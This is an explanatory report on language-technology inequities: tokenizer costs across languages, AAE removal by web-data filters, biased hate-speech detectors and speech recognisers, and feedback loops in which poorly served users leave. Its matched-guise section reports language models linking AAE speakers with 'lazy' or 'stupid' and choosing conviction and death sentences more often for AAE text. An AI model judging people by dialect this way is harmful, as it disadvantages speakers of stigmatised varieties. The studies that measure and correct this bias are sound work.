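A larger vocabulary leaves room for more languages, but the model must store a list of numbers for every token. If each list has 4,096 numbers, another 100,000 tokens add about 410 million. That is minor for a model with hundreds of billions of numbers but a serious burden for one with a billion, small enough to run on a cheap phone or laptop. A larger vocabulary also does little by itself to narrow the gap between languages. The tokenizer of the Chinese model Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and needs 4.61 times as many tokens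 for Marathi as for English, while Sarvam's first tokenizer has a vocabulary of only 68,000 and a ratio of 1.07.

The languages that developers include in the training text matter more. Serval trained a series of small tokenizers that differed only in their share of French. With no French, a French text took about 1.82 times as many tokens as its English equivalent. With 25% French, the ratio fell to 1.17. Raising the share from 25% to 75% reduced the token count of French texts by only another 2.3% and increased that of English texts by 3.8%. A modest share of French therefore brought most of the benefit, although French and English are a favourable case because they are related and share an alphabet.

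A tokenizer can give some of its English vocabulary space to other languages with little effect on English, because the last English tokens in the vocabulary are rare words. Petrov and colleagues calculated that English texts would need only 10% more tokens if GPT-4's tokenizer kept just a third of its vocabulary. They propose building a separate tokenizer for each language, then merging them by repeatedly adding the most useful token for whichever language is worst off. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) applies a similar idea to the merges within byte-pair encoding. Sarvam-30B needs only about 1% more tokens for English than GPT-4o does, which suggests that the effect on English can be very small in practice.

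A tokenizer that is efficient for one language may be inefficient for others. Sarvam's first tokenizer, which is efficient for Marathi, needs 7.41 times as many tokens for Urdu as for English. Serval's French tokenizer uses 30 to 38% more tokens for Spanish and German than Mistral's does. A new tokenizer also doesn't help users of an existing model unless the model is at least partly retrained, because it was trained on the old tokenizer's tokens.

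Some researchers have built models that read bytes directly and need no learned vocabulary, which narrows the gap between languages but doesn't close it. Petrov and colleagues found that Shan takes 3.94 times as many bytes as English, compared with 15 times as many GPT-4 tokens. But no text becomes shorter, because tokenizers merge bytes into larger pieces and so can only reduce their number. The ratio improves mainly because English text becomes more than four times as long, and everyone pays for the extra computation. Since 2023, the large commercial models have stayed with tokens.

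A company could also keep its tokenizer and change its prices, for instance by charging per character. That would still disadvantage some languages, since Burmese needs more than four times as many characters as Cantonese for the same content. A separate price for each language could remove the difference in cost, but answers would still arrive more slowly in languages that need more tokens, and long documents would still reach the input limit sooner.

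### Whether falling prices make the gap matter less

A lower price per token reduces the extra cost in dollars but leaves the ratio between languages unchanged. OpenAI charges $4 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2 for the newer GPT-6 Sol. If both use o200k_base, sending the greeting a million times in Telugu instead of English costs an extra $84 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $42 with GPT-6 Sol. For someone who asks a few questions a day, the difference is a small fraction of a cent even at the higher price.

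The cost difference still matters to organisations that serve many people. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer service chatbot handling 100,000 conversations a month would cost about $100 a month in English and $500 in Odia on GPT-5 mini, assuming that conversations have the same ratios as the translated sentences. On Sarvam's largest model, the Odia version would cost about $54, less than the English version on GPT-5 mini. Choosing a cheaper model can therefore more than offset the language difference if its answers are good enough, which the study did not test. Exchange rates can also cancel a price cut. Somide notes that a dollar rose from 900 to 1,360 naira between January 2024 and June 2026, so the same bill in dollars became 51% more expensive in naira.

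Input limits have grown even faster than prices have fallen. ChatGPT's 4,096-token limit in 2023 was an obstacle in Telugu, but a 922,000-token limit fits about 20,000 Telugu sentences like the one in the example. Speed relative to English has not improved in the same way. A model produces its answer one token at a time, so an answer with seven times as many tokens takes about seven times as long on the same system. The gap is now a minor nuisance for Hindi on the best tokenizers, but it can still make a service impractical for Amharic, Santali or N'Ko on the worst ones.

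### A duty to report token counts

Reporting these figures would take little time or money. According to *TokEval* (Meister, 2026), which provides free software for evaluating tokenizers, an evaluation often takes seconds, while training a model to test a tokenizer can take days or weeks. Researchers do not need access to the tokenizer. Anthropic keeps Claude's private, but Serval measured it through the company's free token-counting service. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) recommends the token ratio as a check that any customer can make before buying.

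A rule would have to specify the text and the formula, because the choice changes the result a good deal. On o200k_base, Câmara gives Yoruba a ratio of 3.14, using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while Somide gives it 1.85. Part of the reason is that Somide divides by the number of words. This lowers the ratio for Yoruba, which tends to use many short words, and raises it for Zulu, which packs more into each word. A comparison of prices should use total tokens for the same content.

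The ratio can also mislead when a tokenizer handles English badly. Câmara reports that a Brazilian tokenizer built from Portuguese has lower ratios than its global competitors for Guarani, Quechua and most other Latin-script languages of the Global South in the study. But each ratio is relative to the tokenizer's own English count, and this tokenizer needs far more tokens for English than for Portuguese, so its high English count may explain some or all of its apparent advantage. Claude's ratio for French is an unremarkable 1.45, yet its tokenizer uses about 122,000 tokens for a French text that takes Mistral's 71,000. Authors should therefore report raw counts along with the ratios.

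The duty would make sense only for papers that introduce a tokenizer or a model, and it would cover only languages with a suitable translated text. The standard set of 200 languages leaves out Bodo, Dogri and Konkani, all officially recognized in India. The duty would not apply to companies that publish no papers, although outsiders can measure most commercial tokenizers. It is harder to say whether publishing the figures changes what developers do. OpenAI released its improved tokenizer a year after the two studies of 2023, but did not mention them in its announcement.

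## How language technology treats speakers of African American English

Language technology works best in English, but it works less well for some English speakers than for others. Over 30 million people speak African American English (AAE), according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). In AAE, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly, "he a pastor" means "he is a pastor", and "cold" can sound like "coal". Not all Black Americans speak AAE, and some AAE speakers are not Black, so comparing a system's results for Black and white people gives only a rough idea of how well it handles the dialect.

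### Filters on training text

Language models learn mostly from web pages, and developers first remove pages they consider unsuitable. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a collection of 365 million English web documents that Google used to train its T5 models. C4's creators discarded every document containing any word from a public list of "bad" words. The list includes ordinary sexual terms and a reclaimed slur that many Black people use among themselves.

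To find out whose writing the list removed, Dodge and colleagues used a program that estimates dialect from word choice. The program had learned from 60 million tweets and US census data which words are typical of places with many Black, Hispanic or white residents. The list had removed 42% of the documents classified as AAE, but only 6.2% of those classified as white-aligned English. The program classified 0.07% of the remaining documents as AAE. The list was also a poor way to find obscene text. Only about 31% of a sample of the removed documents were largely sexual, and others dealt with medicine, science or law. Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers stop using such lists.

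AAE would have been rare in C4 even without the list. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found that it made up only 0.11% of a version of C4 made without the list. C4 may have lost some AAE before the list was applied, because its creators kept only documents that a language-identification program rated at least 99% likely to be English. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) notes that widely used programs of this kind mistake AAE for another language more often than other English.

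Newer collections are not clearly better. In most of those that Deas and colleagues examined, AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents. The share was highest in RedPajama-v2, which applies little filtering. It was lowest, at 0.0009%, in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. They also tested 16 automatic filters, including programs that score text for quality or toxicity, and most were more likely to keep the English of white Americans than AAE. Replacing word lists with more sophisticated filters has evidently not solved the problem.

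These figures all depend on the dialect program, which partly responds to topic. Three native speakers of AAE checked a sample of the C4 documents that the program had classified as AAE. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents with the lowest confidence scores, but in only 23% of those with the highest. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. So some of the "AAE" that the word list removed was probably text about Black music, and C4 contains even less real AAE than the program counted.

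Adding more web text might not help, because much of the AAE online is song lyrics or imitation. Deas and colleagues report that over a quarter of the AAE texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a language model to reproduce, although their three annotators often disagreed about which ones.

### Hate-speech detectors

Websites use automatic detectors to find abusive posts. Developers usually train a detector on posts that paid workers have labeled, so it learns the workers' misunderstandings too. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used sets of labeled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. In both, workers were more likely to label a tweet "offensive" or "abusive" if it had features of AAE.

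Sap and colleagues then trained a detector on each set. The detector trained on the smaller set flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that workers had not considered offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. The other detector flagged 26.0% of non-abusive AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English. Even judged by the workers' own labels, both detectors wrongly flagged AAE tweets more often.

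An overall accuracy score would have hidden this. The first detector was more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), because workers had labeled nearly all the AAE tweets in that set offensive (at least seven in eight, these figures imply). The set's creators had found the tweets by searching for terms from a database of hate speech, so it is a poor sample of what AAE speakers usually write. On a more ordinary sample of tweets, from 4,132 people who had stated their race, the same detector labeled about 20.0% of Black authors' tweets and 13.5% of white authors' tweets offensive.

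Differences in topic could explain part of that smaller gap, but they cannot explain why sentences with the same meaning get different scores. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although the second sentence is no more hostile than the first in AAE.

Sap and colleagues also tried changing the instructions to workers. They showed people 1,351 tweets and asked whether each could offend anyone. With no information about dialect, people answered yes for 42.5% of the AAE tweets. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions identified the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked people to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the participants were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, better instructions are an easy way to reduce bias before it enters the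 data.

Fixing a detector afterwards seems harder. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) recounts a 2021 experiment by Halevy and colleagues in which standard methods for removing bias from a model did not eliminate the gap. The problem can also spread to other systems, because developers who use a biased toxicity detector to clean training text will train their language models on less AAE.

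### Speech recognition

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, WER = (S + D + I) / N. S is the number of words the system replaces, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number the person said. If someone says "she has a cold today" and the system writes "she has coal today", it has replaced "cold" and left out "a", so the word error rate is 2/5, or 40%.

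*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The recordings of the two groups were matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Black men had the highest rate, at 41%. More than half the words were wrong in the transcripts of 23% of the recordings of Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of those of white speakers.

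The cause seems to be pronunciation. The systems' vocabularies included 98 to 99% of the words that each group used, and publicly available language models predicted the Black speakers' word sequences slightly better. Koenecke and colleagues also compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in the same words, and every system made more errors for the Black speakers. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) focuses on one likely source of error, the dropped final consonant in words like "cold". An earlier study of speakers in the Pacific Northwest had found that this was the feature most often behind errors on AAE.

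Region and recording equipment could also have affected the result. All the white speakers lived in California, and all the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States. Researchers recorded the Princeville, North Carolina, interviews on cassette tape. But the tapes cannot explain the median error rate of 31% in Washington, where researchers used digital recorders. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few features of AAE, the median was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. This is good evidence that dialect caused much of the gap.

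In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by comparing people from Washington State who read the same word lists under the same recording conditions. The table shows word error rates, in percent, for Black and white speakers.

| System | Koenecke and colleagues, Black | Koenecke and colleagues, white | Scott and colleagues, Black | Scott and colleagues, white |
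|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28 | 12 | 24 | 14 |
| Amazon | 18 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Google | 17 | 11 | 26 | 16 |
| IBM | 21 | 10 | 21 | 21 |
| Microsoft | 13 | 7 | not tested | not tested |

On average, the systems that Scott and colleagues tested got 20% of words wrong for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. This gap is smaller than the earlier one, which region or recording quality may have inflated. But people also tend to use fewer dialect features when they read aloud, which could explain the smaller gap. With only four speakers in each group, the results for individual companies mean little. The paper appeared in 2025, but the tests date from 2022.

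The gap also appears in medical settings. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, tested recognisers on conversations between patients and nurses in home healthcare. Amazon's general transcription service had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. A nurse would have to correct the notes by hand at either rate, but errors are more likely to remain in Black patients' notes. African American users of voice technology also felt "othered" when a system failed to understand them, according to *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021).

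Evidence about the newest systems is less direct. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports error rates between 28.5% and 56.4% for five open systems on AAE conversations. But it gives no comparable figures for white speakers, and the most accurate of the five was the smallest version of OpenAI's Whisper, which came out in 2022.

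*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025. The gap between standard English and the worst-served accent clearly shrank over time on only two of the eight sets of recordings. This shows that a gap between accents can persist while recognisers improve in general. The study doesn't show what happened to AAE, because most of the accents came from second-language speakers of English.

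Further training on AAE recordings can reduce the gap in error rates. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes a program that identifies such recordings, which the researchers used to train an existing recogniser further. Its error rate on AAE fell by a relative 7.7%, and the gap with mainstream English shrank by a relative 38.9%. If errors on mainstream English stayed the same, the original gap was about a fifth of the AAE error rate, compared with nearly half in the study by Koenecke and colleagues. The method may therefore achieve less on systems with larger gaps.

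### Language models and matched-guise tests

A language model can understand AAE and still treat its speakers unfairly. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by adapting the matched-guise method from the study of language attitudes. In the original method, listeners hear the same content in two languages or dialects and describe the speakers, so differences in the descriptions reveal attitudes towards the language or dialect.

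Hofmann and colleagues gave 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in AAE and standard American English. One AAE tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard version begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a sentence that did not mention race, such as "a person who says ... tends to be", and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word.

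The effect of dialect on an adjective is the difference between two logarithms, averaged over many pairs of texts:

q = log P(adjective | AAE text) − log P(adjective | standard text)

If "lazy" has a probability of 1.2% after the AAE version and 1.0% after the standard version, q is about 0.18. A positive value means the model associates the word more strongly with AAE.

The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951 also ranked these words among their top five for African Americans. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the strongest associations were all positive, such as "brilliant".

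The same method showed that the models associated standard English most strongly with jobs that usually require a degree, such as professor, psychologist and economist. They associated AAE with cooks, soldiers, guards, singers and comedians. In general, the more strongly a model linked a job to AAE, the lower the job's prestige, although the strength of the link accounted for only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

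Hofmann and colleagues also invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written. When the charge was an unspecified crime, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases with AAE text and 62.1% with standard text. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with AAE text and 22.8% with standard text. All the models chose conviction more often for AAE, and all except T5 chose the death penalty more often.

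### Why training left covert prejudice in place

After training a model on web text, developers usually train it on human feedback. People compare the model's answers, and the training makes it more likely to give answers like the ones they preferred. To measure the effect, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. They rated the models' associations on a scale from -2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). Associations with African Americans as a named group improved from 0.22 to 1.05. Associations with AAE text barely changed, from -1.15 to -1.03, a difference that could be due to chance.

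They suggest that people giving feedback recognise open racism and mark it down, but rarely notice prejudice against a dialect. The common sets of feedback data contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of AAE and standard English alike. A model could therefore learn to avoid insulting Black people while still associating "he be" with "lazy". Filters that remove openly racist web pages can also miss prejudice against a dialect, as can safety tests that always name the race. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one pair of models that may have differed in other ways. Larger models understood AAE better but showed more covert prejudice.

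Abdullah and Orji repeated the test on ten publicly downloadable models, using 260 sentences and three housing-related roles. On average, AAE made negative adjectives about 3% more probable for a tenant, 24% for a neighbour and 22% for a roommate. Nigerian Pidgin also raised their probability in all three roles, and for a neighbour it more than doubled the probability of "foreign". Standard Nigerian English lowered the probability of negative adjectives, so signs that a speaker was Nigerian cannot alone explain the Pidgin results.

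These effects are modest. Abdullah and Orji also tested the models after replacing the differences in dialect with trivial ones, such as whether a person likes red or blue. The effects of dialect were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as those of the trivial differences. With AAE, "clean" and "dirty" both became more probable as descriptions of a roommate, which suggests that unfamiliar text may disturb a model's predictions in general. Abdullah and Orji reply that random disturbance would not lead models to link "shady" with AAE and "corrupt" with Pidgin, or shift so many different models in the same direction. Their reply gives a convincing reason to think the prejudice is real, though it doesn't show that the prejudice is large.

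The most obvious objection to all these tests is that the prompts are contrived, since courts do not convict people on the strength of a tweet. Hofmann and colleagues accept that their tasks are artificial, but point out that employers already use AI to screen applicants, sometimes including their social media posts. But in a real job application, the model would also see qualifications and work history, which might outweigh the effect of dialect, and many applicants switch to standard English in formal writing. Abdullah and Orji say that differences in probability do not by themselves establish allocational harm, and cite evidence that such measures correlate only weakly with bias in actual use. A better test would give a model complete job applications that differ only in dialect and compare whom it recommends.

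Differences in topic are less of a problem here than in the studies of web text and tweets, because the paired sentences have the same meaning and tweets with different content gave similar results. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general dislike of dialects or mistakes could not explain their findings.

The method is hard to apply to commercial models because it needs the probabilities a model assigns to particular words, which companies often withhold. Hofmann and colleagues had to modify it for some of their GPT-4 experiments. The strongest evidence for 2026 is therefore about open models, even though many people use commercial ones.

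*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that six open models tended to continue AAE text in standard English, and proposes a fix. The researchers found a pattern in the models' internal calculations that distinguishes the two dialects, and shifted those calculations towards AAE while the models were writing. This required no further training and improved the match with the user's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative did.

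But a model that can write in AAE may still judge its speakers unfairly, and its writing can introduce new stereotypes. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared AAE generated by three models with the language of native speakers and found that the models reproduced stereotypes about African Americans. It is also unclear whether companies will adopt these fixes. Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Data Equity*, surveyed 47 people who work with language data in the United States and found persistent tension between commercial goals and fairness.

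### Why counting languages misses this harm

A rule requiring researchers to test several languages would not have revealed any of these problems. Meta built its MMS recogniser to cover more languages, but Metzger and colleagues found that no test in its technical report was designed to cover different English accents. The English recordings in FLEURS, a popular multilingual speech test, are in mainstream American English, so a team could test its system on every language in FLEURS without learning how well it recognises AAE.

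Even a test that includes AAE can hide the gap in an average. Suppose Black speakers provide 5% of the recordings and have a word error rate of 35%, while everyone else has a rate of 19%. The overall rate would be 19.8%, almost the same as the rate for everyone else.

A requirement to report results by dialect would be more useful. It would be fairly cheap for speech, because researchers already have collections of AAE recordings with careful transcripts. It would cost more for web text, because the program that Dodge and colleagues used to identify dialect is too unreliable on its own, and authors would have to pay native speakers to check at least a sample.

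## How an early gap between user groups can grow

Suppose a speech recogniser makes more errors for AAE speakers than for other users, and some AAE speakers stop using it as a result. If the company trains the next version on its users' recordings, AAE will make up a smaller share of the training data, and the new version may make even more errors on it. If more AAE speakers then leave, that share will shrink again, and this feedback loop can keep widening the gap in accuracy.

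### A formula for who stays

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the loop with a formula for a group's size in the next round of training:

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here λₖ(t) is the number of users from group k in round t, Rₖ is the current model's average error for those users, and bₖ is the number of new users who join the group each round. The function ν gives the share of users who stay, which always falls as the error rises. In the simplest version, ν(R) = 1 − R, so a group with a 30% error rate loses 30% of its users each round.

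Suppose, using invented numbers, that 900 speakers of standard English and 100 speakers of AAE join as users each round. The error rate is always 10% for the first group. For AAE speakers, it is 30% when they make up 10% of users, and it rises by two percentage points for each percentage point their share falls. In round 2, 70 of the first 100 AAE speakers remain and 100 more join, for a total of 170.

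| Round | Standard English users | AAE users | AAE share | AAE error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 1,710 | 170 | 9.0% | 31.9% |
| 3 | 2,439 | 216 | 8.1% | 33.7% |
| 4 | 3,095 | 243 | 7.3% | 35.4% |

The user base eventually settles at about 221 AAE speakers and 9,000 others. AAE speakers then make up 2.4% of users, and the error rate on AAE is 45%. Most of the fall in their share would happen even if the product never got worse for them. With a constant 30% error rate, they would settle at 333 users, or 3.6%, because they leave faster than the others.

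In the table, the number of AAE users rises while their share falls. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that a model's error for a group depends on the group's share rather than its number, because standard training minimises the average error over all users, so a small improvement for a large group can outweigh a serious loss for a small one. This assumption is realistic for a simple model that has to compromise between groups. A large model with enough capacity to learn both dialects might get better at AAE as recordings accumulate, whatever their share.

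The loop can also start with equal groups. Suppose a program must choose one number for everyone. Half the users want −1, the other half want 1, and the error is the squared distance from what they want. Choosing 0 gives everyone an error of 1. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the number with the lowest average error moves towards what that group wants, and more of its members stay. If the fraction of a group that stays each round is ν(R) = e^(−R), where R is the group's average error, a small imbalance grows by about 10% per round, until the program serves almost only one group.

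Hashimoto and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulation of two equally large groups. The model had to separate two kinds of cases with a single straight line, and the best line for one group did no better than random guessing for the other. In most runs, one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. A company that retrained its model every month would take 25 years to reach that point, so an initial imbalance is probably a more pressing concern than one that develops by chance.

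### Training for the worst-off group

As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a kind of worst-case training. It minimises an upper limit on the average loss (the numerical penalty for wrong predictions) of any group above a chosen size, such as 10% of users, rather than the average loss across all users. They present it as an application of the philosopher John Rawls's standard of fairness, under which an inequality is acceptable if it improves the position of the worst-off group.

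This method does not require the developer to know who belongs to which group. It ignores every training example with a loss below a threshold η and minimises the average of the squared excess, max(loss − η, 0)². If η is 1, examples with losses of 0.5, 2 and 4 count as 0, 1 and 9. Training therefore focuses on the model's worst errors, many of which will come from a group it serves badly. In the simulation, the method kept accuracy at about 80%.

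But high losses can also come from garbled recordings or data that someone has planted to mislead the model, and the method cannot distinguish these from a minority group's data. Hashimoto and colleagues also consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the worst-off group it protects may not be the one that has historically faced discrimination.

The researchers then tested the method on autocomplete programs, which suggest the next word as someone types. They trained the programs on 366,361 tweets, with AAE making up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the mix, and used both standard training and DRO for each mix. Paid online workers retyped ten tweets, either all in AAE or all in standard English, with help from one of the programs. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and answered whether they would use such a program. The researchers put the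 1,000 responses into their formula to simulate later rounds.

For the AAE tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would use the program from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for standard English. If those shares stayed constant, the increase would double the long-run number of AAE users, from 3.3 to 6.7 times the number who arrive each round.

This is good evidence that a change in training can make autocomplete more useful for writing AAE, but weak evidence about whether AAE speakers would leave. The researchers assigned each worker a dialect and asked in the survey whether the worker would use the suggestions for "your own writing task", which for many workers was probably not in AAE. The workers also had no real product to abandon. Later models of the loop, such as *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019)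 and *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (2023), also rely on the assumption that people leave when a system is inaccurate.

Worst-case training has been difficult to apply to multilingual speech recognition. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) tested a common version that gives more weight to languages with high losses. This method raised the error rate of the worst-served language in 7 of 14 settings and the average error rate in all 14. One reason is that longer recordings produce higher losses. Spanish had many long recordings, so it received a large weight even though it was already among the best-recognised languages.

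Bartelds and colleagues corrected for length and slowed the growth of weights that were already large. Their version reduced the error rate for the worst-served language in all 14 settings and the average error rate in 13. In the best case, the share of wrong characters in Cantonese fell from 97.2% to 51.4%, but a transcript with half its characters wrong is still almost useless. Worst-case training is also limited to the data a company has, so it can give more weight to the AAE speakers who remain but cannot make up for the missing recordings of those who left.

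### Søgaard's simulation

Companies often try a new product on people who are keen on technology, so its user base is unbalanced from the start. *Should We Ban English NLP for a Year?* (Søgaard, 2022) simulates how this imbalance might develop. A company recruits 55 first users, 5 of them from the minority group, and expects accuracy for the minority to catch up as more people join. Each step adds up to 20 users, and each group grows in proportion to the product's accuracy for it. The model is a decision tree that classifies each case using at most four yes-or-no questions in a row. In simulations on four synthetic datasets, the gap in accuracy between the groups widened over time.

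The simulation shows that the company is wrong to assume a gap will close by itself. It doesn't measure how often gaps widen in practice, because it includes no real users and assumes a link between accuracy and growth. A tree with four levels also has at most 16 endpoints, so it may be too small to learn the patterns of both groups.

The result may also depend on how the groups grow, which the paper does not fully specify. Suppose up to ten people from each group can join at each step, and the product is 90% accurate for the majority and 60% for the minority. If nine people from the majority and six from the minority join each time, the minority's share rises from 9% to 32% after ten steps. Its share would fall if growth also depended on a group's current size, for instance because users recommend the product to friends.

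Søgaard uses the loop to argue for restrictions on research in English, and writes that gaps between groups "gradually widen until they become a matter of night and day". Four toy datasets cannot support such a general claim. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), retraining on new data instead made the sample more representative of both groups, although this took much longer for one of them.

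### Evidence from products in use

Direct evidence of this feedback loop would require a company to publish its error rates, user departures and training data for each group over several years. The public data from 2025 and 2026 cover only parts of the loop.

Some evidence suggests that people use AI less when it works badly in their language. Misra and colleagues, who estimated the 20% shortfall discussed earlier for countries with low-resource languages, also checked whether it was growing. They put it at 14% in 2024 and 21% in 2025, but a direct test found no significant change, so the difference could be due to chance. One year may be too short to detect the feedback loop.

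Microsoft also estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI in the Global North (mainly richer countries) and the Global South. The figures for 2025 come from its *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), and those for early 2026 come from its *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The latest figures come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

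| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap has widened in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio has hardly changed because use has grown at nearly the same rate in both regions. Even a clear increase would not prove that the loop caused it. According to Digital Today, a news site, the Microsoft study attributes the gap to problems with electricity, internet connections and digital skills.

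Microsoft attributes faster adoption in South Korea, Thailand and Japan in early 2026 partly to better performance in Asian languages. If that is right, people respond to quality, as Hashimoto and colleagues assume, but their response can also narrow a gap once a developer improves the product. Hausa scores also jumped between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, although few people can have found the earlier model useful in Hausa, which is further evidence against a strong feedback loop in chatbots.

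People may also keep using a chatbot but stop writing to it in their own language. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analysed 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who mainly wrote in English exceeded the estimated share of the population who knew it. African languages were almost absent. Most languages in which models scored below about 65% on a standard test appeared less than a hundredth as often as English, and the average score for the five African languages with results was 41.3%.

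The company would then keep its users but collect almost no data in their languages, so counting users by country would not reveal the feedback loop. The study does not prove that poor quality caused the switch to English, since early adopters may know more English than their neighbours. It also left out anyone with fewer than five conversations, so it cannot show how many people tried the chatbot in their own language and gave up. Models have also improved considerably since 2024.

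How much this affects later chatbots depends on how much they learn from user feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) explain in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that many researchers consider such feedback too noisy to be very useful. They found that models fixed specific problems more often when given this feedback, but that automatic judges often preferred the worse answers. If companies respond by training more on feedback, the people who use chatbots most will have more influence on how chatbots work. In the survey by Bassignana and colleagues, the most frequent users were people of higher social status.

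### When the loop does not occur

A company can stop the loop by collecting or buying data from people who do not use its product. In the example with 900 and 100 arrivals, it would eventually need recordings from about 670 other AAE speakers each round to keep their share of the data at 10%. The AAE error rate would then stay at 30%, three times the rate for everyone else, so closing the gap would take more data or a better method. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) studies a related loop, in which language models learn from earlier models' text, and finds that a relatively small amount of real text is enough to keep training stable. A funder could also pay for a public collection of recordings that any developer may use.

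The loop also depends on people being able to leave. A patient does not choose the speech recogniser her nurse uses, so her speech stays in the data however many errors the recogniser makes. The gap therefore does not grow through departures, but she still gets worse service.

If people can choose among several services, a group may find one that suits it. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) shows mathematically that groups tend to settle with different services, and that this can serve them better than a single service would. Sarvam AI's models for Indian languages are an example. But a provider has to consider the group worth serving, and the other services may get worse for that group. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) proves that services which learn only from their own users can become overspecialised and do badly for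 everyone else.

Models that learn mainly from general web text depend much less on who uses them. If every Yoruba speaker stopped using a chatbot, the Yoruba text already online would still be available to train the next version. This is probably the main reason to expect a weaker feedback loop in chatbots than in a speech recogniser trained on its users' recordings. A slower loop could still operate if people who use AI in English also begin to publish more in English, leaving less new web text in their own languages. None of these studies measured whether that is happening.

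## Writing assistants and the shift towards American style

A writing assistant that costs everyone the same can still lead some people to write more like others. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this on 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in one country their whole lives. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

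Some participants wrote alone, and others had autocomplete from GPT-4o, OpenAI's latest model at the time. When they paused, the program suggested up to ten words in grey, which they could accept with the Tab key or ignore by continuing to type. The researchers gave the model the topic but no information about the writer's country.

### Time saved

| | Indians alone | Indians with AI | Americans alone | Americans with AI |
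|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24 | 36 | 29 | 29 |
| Average seconds per text | 278 | 180 | 232 | 161 |
| Share of the text that came from suggestions | none | 53% | none | 42% |

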